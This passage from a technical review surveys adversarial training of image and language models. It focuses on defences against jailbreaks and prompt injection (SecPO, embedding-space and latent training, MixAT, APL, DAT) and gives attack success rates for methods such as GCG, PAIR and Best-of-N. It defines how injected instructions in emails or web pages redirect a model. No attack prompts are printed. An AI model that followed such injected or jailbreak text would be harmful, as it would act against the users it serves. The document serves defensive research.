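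The training images can resemble the test images without being copied from them. A good generator that produces hundreds of millions of CIFAR-like images will produce some that are close to almost any CIFAR-like image. It should also produce close matches for a fresh set of test images, so the robustness should carry over. The 1% experiment doesn't rule this out, because choosing that 1% requires looking at the test images. It shows that nearby training images are the useful ones, but not that a model trained on the full dataset would do worse on new images of the same kind.

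*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) used a separate network to sort 6 million synthetic images into ten groups by how closely they resembled real CIFAR-10 images. A ResNet-18 trained on the most realistic group was up to 4 points more robust than one trained on the least realistic group. Resemblance to real images therefore helps robustness even when nobody selects the images by their similarity to the test set.

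Results from a single architecture also suggest that much of the gain is real. The table lists RobustBench entries for WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10.

| Added training images | Year | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 57.14% |
| Real images | 2020 | 65.87% |
| 1 million synthetic | 2021 | 64.20% |
| 100 million synthetic | 2021 | 66.10% |
| 50 million synthetic, from a better generator | 2023 | 70.69% |

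The first two entries come from the same paper, and adding real images raised robust accuracy by 8.7 points. This is almost as much as the gain from 100 million synthetic images, so robust accuracy can improve substantially without a generator. The further 4.6 points from better synthetic images are harder to interpret because a better generator also produces closer matches to the test images.

The objection is strongest against the claim that these models would be equally robust on photographs from other sources, which could be tested directly on newly collected photographs. AdvXL trained on web photographs instead of synthetic images, so the objection doesn't apply to it in this form, but a web collection can also contain near-copies of ImageNet test images. ΔCLIP's robustness on datasets as different as ImageNet and Stanford Cars is some evidence that near-copies of one test set can't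 explain the gains from web-scale training.

### Ordinary training on more data

Models can also gain some robustness to much weaker attacks from their training data, without adversarial training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their attacks change colours, overlay geometric masks, add objects, blur or otherwise corrupt the image, or replace the photograph with a drawing or an image in another style. These changes can be large and visible, and none of the attacks uses the model's gradients.

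The attacks' success rate fell by 3.2 points with each tenfold increase in training data, but models trained on more data also tended to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two factors, a tenfold increase in data accounted for a drop of only 0.46 points, while a tenfold increase in parameters accounted for 12.5 points. From the smallest dataset to the largest, data accounted for a drop of about two points.

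This doesn't carry over to the small, worst-case perturbations that adversarial training targets. OpenAI's CLIP was trained on 400 million images without adversarial training, and in the tests from *Double Visual Defense* it had 0% accuracy on all 15 datasets at a perturbation size of 4/255.

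## Cheaper attacks for training language models

An attack on an image can change every pixel slightly, but an attack on text has to change whole words or parts of words. Finding an adversarial example therefore takes far more computation for a language model, so researchers have looked for substitutes for the full search. Most of this work concerns jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user words a harmful request so that the model answers instead of refusing. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads while working for someone else. Papers on both report the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the attack works, so a lower rate means a more robust model.

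### Why text takes longer to attack

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its first layer converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A program can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to an embedding, as it can for a pixel, but a step along that gradient usually leads to a point that matches no token. The program can therefore use the gradient only to choose replacement tokens that might raise the loss. It then has to run the model on each candidate because, as with sparse attacks on images, the gradient doesn't reliably predict the effect of such large changes.

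The curved two-feature classifier from the first section illustrates the problem. Its score at (0.6, 0.5) is 0.2, and the attacker wants a negative score. Suppose the two features are the coordinates of an embedding and the vocabulary contains only three possible replacements.

| Replacement | Score the gradient predicts | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.5) | −1.00 | 5.40 |
| (0.55, 0.6) | −0.15 | −0.05 |
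| (0.6, 0.55) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The gradient ranks the first replacement higher, but that replacement moves the score the wrong way. Testing each candidate is the only way to find out that the second one works.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SecPO* that the fastest gradient-based text attacks take about one GPU-minute per example. At that rate, attacking each of their 19,157 training examples once would take about 320 GPU-hours. They instead used one Google language model to propose wordings and another to score the results. This search tested 240 candidates per example, or about 4.6 million in total, and the model in training wrote a reply of up to 1,536 tokens for each one. Training Llama-3.1-8B took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours. That figure includes the training itself but not the compute for the two Google models.

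### Keeping a pool of attacks

Mazeika and colleagues (2024) kept a pool of attack prompts throughout training and updated it as the model changed, instead of starting a new search for every example. ATTA, described in the section on reuse, does much the same with image perturbations.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, call this the first adversarial training algorithm for large language models and write its loss as

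−log p(safe reply | attacked prompt) − log(1 − p(harmful reply | attacked prompt)) − log p(normal answer | normal prompt).

The first two terms teach the model to refuse, and the last keeps it useful, since a model that refused everything would do well on the first two. A pool reduces searching, but every refresh still requires a search through text.

### Perturbing embeddings instead of text

Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) avoided that search by attacking the embeddings without converting the result back into text. PGD works on embeddings as it does on pixels. They used it to look for a change to each token's embedding, of length at most ε, that made the harmful reply as likely as possible. They then trained the model to make the safe reply more likely than the harmful one on the perturbed embeddings, with a separate loss on normal conversations.

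*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier training on text attacks. Fu and Wang trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in 13 to 17 minutes each. They updated a small set of added weights and used different data from Chen and colleagues, so the times aren't directly comparable with the 18 hours above.

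The table gives some of Fu and Wang's results before and after embedding-space training. GCG is a gradient-guided search over tokens, and PAIR uses another language model to reword the request. The win rate is the share of ordinary instructions for which a judge preferred the model's answer to that of an older reference model.

| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
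| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |

Robustness carried over to both kinds of text attack, although the attacks used in training produced no text. But the models became worse at ordinary tasks, and Mistral-7B lost most of its usefulness. Some of the drop in attack success may have come from this decline, because a model that answers badly in general will also give fewer usable answers to harmful requests.

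### Why the protection can carry over to text

Most perturbed embeddings match no text that anyone could type, so it isn't obvious why training on them should help. Fu and Wang studied the question in a linear transformer, a simplified language model whose attention has no nonlinear operation. Its prompt is a list of N number pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) that follow a hidden linear rule, then a query x_q for which the model must predict y. Training perturbs the embedding of each xᵢ by up to ε. The test attack instead changes the original values of xᵢ in the last M pairs, by up to ρ each. They proved that the squared error under the test attack is at most of order

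(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant.

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, and σ_min is the smallest of them. They measure how much the matrix stretches its input in different directions. For a given embedding matrix, a larger ε in training lowers this bound, so perturbing embeddings can protect against changes to the input itself.

A one-dimensional case shows what the model learns. Suppose each x is a single number with mean 0 and variance 1, the embedding multiplies it by w, and N is large. Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model's prediction then reduces to

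w² / (w² + ε²) · (average of xᵢyᵢ) · x_q.

When ε = 0, the fraction is 1 and the prediction is correct. When w = 1 and ε = 3, the fraction is one tenth, so changing any xᵢ has a tenth of its former effect, but the prediction is also a tenth of the correct value. The model becomes more robust by relying less on its prompt. Real language models can become robust in other ways, but this trade-off is consistent with the lower win rates in the table.

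The theorem has a narrower scope than the experiments. It covers small changes to numbers instead of swapped tokens, and it uses an upper bound that Fu and Wang substituted for the training loss to make the problem solvable. It gives a reason the protection can carry over, but no estimate of how much protection a real model gets.

Fu and Wang also tried penalizing the variance of the singular values, because the bound depends on them. Vicuna-7B's win rate rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, while GCG's success rate rose only from 12.6% to 16.4%. But Llama-3.1-8B's win rate fell from 45.7% to 29.7%. The penalty may not explain Vicuna-7B's higher win rate, because Fu and Wang also cut the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1. Varying the penalty's strength from 0.2 to 1 had no consistent effect.

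### Inner layers and mixed attacks

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the vectors that pass between a model's inner layers. It also avoids text search, but the PGD steps still take up most of the computation. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that an eight-step attack accounted for about two-thirds of the total computation for language models used as classifiers.

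One method reduces the computation needed for adversarial training by running the attack on a smaller copy of the model and applying the resulting perturbation to the full model. To make the copy, the researchers scored each neuron in the feed-forward blocks by its activation times its gradient, summed over a small set of training examples, and removed the lowest-scoring 25%. This cut the computation per training step by about 20%.

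He and colleagues also froze the model's weights and trained only a small correction to its inner vectors, with 0.0118% as many parameters. Correcting the last token alone failed, because attention lets the last position draw on earlier tokens that are still perturbed. The correction worked much better when applied to a window of tokens at the end of the input, in an early or middle layer. Together, the two changes saved 29.6% of the computation per step, with what they call a moderate loss of robustness. By comparison, going from ten attack steps to one saves about 80% of the computation in image training.

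MixAT (Dékány and colleagues, 2025) trains on both attacked text and perturbed embeddings. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) report that MixAT takes about as long as embedding-space training alone. They tested both methods with four attacks on 40 harmful requests. The attacks' average success rate against Zephyr-7B was 85.6% with no defence, 7.5% after embedding-space training and 1.25% after MixAT. Against Llama-3-8B it was 6.25% after embedding-space training and 3.1% after MixAT. With so few requests, the difference on Llama-3-8B is about five successful attacks out of 160.

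WARDEN does not change the attack but gives more weight to the examples with the highest losses. Each example's weight is proportional to exp(L/T), where L is its loss and T is a temperature adjusted automatically during training. For four examples with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3, the last gets 71% of the weight at T = 1 and 29% at T = 10. On Mistral-7B, this weighting lowered average attack success after embedding-space training from 10.0% to 5.6%, with similar computation. On Llama-3-8B, one version of WARDEN lowered attack success to 0%, but the model answered only 65% of harmless questions properly.

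### Training an attacker alongside the model

A language model can also learn to write the attacks, much as the amortised generators in an earlier section learned to output image perturbations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, trained an attacker and a defender in turn. Their method, APL, starts from prompts that each come with a preferred reply and a worse one. In each round:

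1. The attacker writes several versions of each prompt.
2. The program scores each version by how much more likely it makes the worse reply than the preferred one.
3. The attacker trains to favour the highest-scoring version over the lowest-scoring one.
4. The defender trains to give the preferred reply to the highest-scoring version.

Both models learn through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one output over another while keeping it close to the original model. The score uses only the probabilities of two existing replies, so the defender doesn't have to write a new reply for every version or have an outside model judge the result.

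On Mistral-7B, APL reduced the share of harmful outputs from 5.88% to 0.43% and cut the success of several attacks by 21–65%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell only from 6.78 to 6.59.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, used reinforcement learning instead, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. They trained the attacker alone first, because an untrained attacker would lose to the defender too easily to be a useful opponent. They then updated the two models alternately and mixed harmless requests into the defender's training, so that refusing everything would not be rewarded. The defenders reached competitive safety and kept their general abilities, but the attackers' prompts became less varied as training went on. Two recent techniques for preventing this did not help. The reinforcement learning method compares attacks on the same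 request and reinforces the most successful, which probably favours repeating whatever already works. A defender can then become robust to a narrow set of attacks but remain vulnerable to others.

Other groups have varied the set-up. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, Self-RedTeam (2025) uses a single model that switches between attacking and defending, while AdvGame (2025) trains two separate models with a form of DPO. The AdvGame researchers had found that the type of reinforcement learning Bullwinkel and colleagues used was unstable.

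Chen and colleagues rejected reinforcement learning for SecPO because they considered it almost infeasible outside the leading AI companies. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft showed that it is possible with attackers of 7 and 14 billion parameters and a defender of 7 billion.

### What a full text search achieved

SecPO is the main test so far of what a thorough text search can do against prompt injection. Chen and colleagues built on Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence that uses DPO to train a model on injections made from fixed templates. They replaced the fixed injections with the best of 240 candidates and changed the loss.

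Both losses are −log σ(m), where σ is the logistic function and m is

m = β · [ log( p(good | attacked) / p₀(good | z) ) − log( p(bad | attacked) / p₀(bad | z) ) ].

Here p is the model in training and p₀ is the original model. "Good" is the reply that completes the user's task, and "bad" is the reply that follows the injection. The input to the original model is z, which is the attacked input in DPO and the clean input in the SecPO loss.

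Suppose β = 0.1 and the original model favours the bad reply by 20 log units on the attacked input, and the good reply by 20 on the clean one. Once the model being trained gives both replies equal probability, m is 2 under DPO and the loss is only 0.13, because the model has already improved a lot on the original. Under SecPO, m is −2 and the loss is 2.13, so training still pushes strongly towards the good reply.

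The table shows the effect of each of the two changes separately. It gives success rates for three attacks that adapt to the trained model and were not used in training. Genetic and TAP are searches with up to 800 attempts per example, and PISmith trains a new attacker model for each defender.

| Model | Training | Genetic | TAP | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed injections, DPO | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
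| | Searched injections, DPO | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| | Searched injections, SecPO loss | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Fixed injections, DPO | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| | Stored injections, DPO | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% |
| | Stored injections, SecPO loss | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% |

Average scores on six tests of general ability barely changed for either model. The training data contained no examples of a model using tools, but the protection carried over to such tasks. On 80 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that use tools, an adaptive attack succeeded in 8.8% of cases against the larger model, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign.

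The larger model trained on injections that the search had found against the smaller one, so it needed no search of its own. Its training took 7 hours on eight H200 GPUs (56 GPU-hours), although it has more than three times as many parameters. Mądry and colleagues found that image perturbations made against another network transfer poorly to a robust model. Injections may transfer better because they work through their meaning rather than the details of a model's weights. With DPO, the larger model trained on stored injections was less robust to the two searches than the smaller model trained on fresh ones, but with the SecPO loss the two were almost equally robust. The models differ in other ways, so the table can't show exactly how much protection a fresh search would have added.

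### When embedding-space training did not help

Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the text search with an attack on embeddings. They inserted ten adjustable vectors into or after each injection, in one of three arrangements, and optimised them for five or ten steps before each DPO update. The table gives success rates for fixed attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

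| Training | Attack success | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 46.5% |
| Fixed text injections | 1.8% | 46.7% |
| Vectors at random positions, 5 / 10 steps | 7.0% / 4.4% | 45.3% / 40.4% |
| Vectors between sentences, 5 / 10 steps | 3.3% / 2.2% | 45.2% / 25.9% |
| Vectors at the end, 5 / 10 steps | 4.4% / 2.2% | 46.7% / 38.9% |

All six embedding-space versions did worse than training on fixed text. Training with more attack steps reduced attack success in every arrangement, but it also lowered the models' general ability, in one case by almost half.

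This seems to conflict with the results of Fu and Wang, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Fu and Wang | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Refuse harmful requests | Ignore instructions hidden in data and finish the user's task |
| Attacker | The user, who writes the whole prompt | A third party, who controls only some of the data |
| Training objective | Safe reply over harmful reply, plus a loss on normal conversations | DPO, anchored to the original model |
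| Perturbation | Every token in the prompt, by up to 0.05 | Ten added vectors |
| Test | Mostly attacks that adapt to the model | Fixed attacks |
| Compared with | No defence | Training on fixed text |

The choice of comparison explains much of the conflict. Embedding-space training greatly reduced attack success in both experiments compared with no defence, but in Chen and colleagues' test it gave no benefit beyond that of training on fixed text.

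APL's experiments had a similar result for jailbreaks. They included CAPO, a form of embedding-space training that, like DPO, learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Four attacks on Mistral-7B had an average success rate of 39.5% after ordinary DPO and 38.8% after CAPO.

The training objective may matter as much as the attack. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, neither of two objectives was better on both models. Average attack success against Mistral-7B was 44.1% after CAPO but 10.0% after the version of embedding-space training that Fu and Wang used. Against Llama-2-7B, almost no attacks succeeded after CAPO, while 10.6% succeeded after the other version.

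The fixed test is also a poor guide to robustness. Training on fixed text held attack success to 1.8% on that test, but the Genetic search broke the same model in 89.1% of cases. The difference between 1.8% and 7.0% is therefore weak evidence of which model would withstand an adaptive attack, and Chen and colleagues report no adaptive results for the embedding-space versions. Their finding that general ability falls with ten steps is better supported.

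### How the computation grows with model size

Most of these experiments use models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, so it matters how the compute needed for adversarial training changes with model size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed data from Howe and colleagues, who had adversarially trained classifiers based on Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text. The classifiers came in eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and their main task was to recognise spam.

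In each round, the program attacked 200 examples with GCG and then trained the model on 1,000 clean and attacked ones. Canale measured the total computation, including the attacks, needed to bring GCG's success rate down to 10% or less and keep it there at the next checkpoint. All 16 runs reached this target, and the computation grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much computation.

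Larger models needed fewer examples, with the number falling as N^−0.42. Each example takes computation roughly proportional to N, so the total should grow as about N^0.58, which is close to the measured exponent. Ordinary pretraining of these models takes computation proportional to N, so the computation for the defence fell from about 0.3% of pretraining for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. On three other tasks, the exponent was between 0.35 and 0.49.

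The number of training rounds also fell as models grew, from 60 for the smallest to five for the largest, which may have inflated the compute measured for small models and made the exponent too low. Among the four smallest models, which all used the same number of rounds, the exponent was 0.25, but the interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87. The largest classifier was also much smaller than the models in the experiments above, and a classifier only has to choose a label, whereas those models have to write a safe reply.

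Howe and colleagues also trained classifiers against a weaker attack that tries random tokens. None of these classifiers, at any size or on any task, reduced GCG's success rate to the 10% target. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%. Training against a weak attack can therefore fail to reach a given level of robustness with any amount of compute that Howe and colleagues used, in which case generating each example with less compute saves nothing.

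### Covering the range of prompts

Training on stronger attacks against each prompt may not protect a model against prompts unlike any in the training set. Hu and colleagues note that adversarially trained models can resist a heavily optimised attack yet answer the same request when it is translated into another language or put in the past tense. They distinguish two sources of error in training. The attack may fail to find the worst change to a given prompt, which is the problem most of this section covers, or the training set may include too few of the prompts people might write.

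To reduce the second error, they used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Given a harmful reply, the diffusion model writes prompts that might have led to that reply. They generated 1,000 prompts for each kind of harmful behaviour and kept the 16 that worked best on the original model, for a total of 1,600. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), then applies embedding-space attacks to these prompts. The diffusion model writes the prompts only once, but the embedding-space attacks keep adapting to the current weights.

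The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3-8B. Best-of-N tries many random variations of a prompt, and Inpainting uses prompts from a diffusion model. In the last column, a request counts as broken if any tested attack succeeded.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Embedding-space | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
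| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

DAT, which combines wider coverage with embedding-space attacks, protected the model against both Best-of-N and Inpainting. The model was vulnerable to Best-of-N when trained without the embedding-space attacks, and to Inpainting when trained without the wider coverage. All the adversarially trained models refused more harmless requests than the original.

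Training on more prompts helped only if the prompts were effective. Using 16 prompts per behaviour instead of one lowered the Inpainting attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 prompts, the attack succeeded 61% of the time, more often than after training on a single effective prompt.

DAT's lead depends almost entirely on its results against Inpainting, which was also used to generate its training prompts. MixAT did slightly better against GCG and PAIR. The results are therefore good evidence that a defence can leave a model vulnerable to whole kinds of prompt, but weaker evidence that DAT would protect against kinds that neither its diffusion model nor its embedding-space attacks cover.
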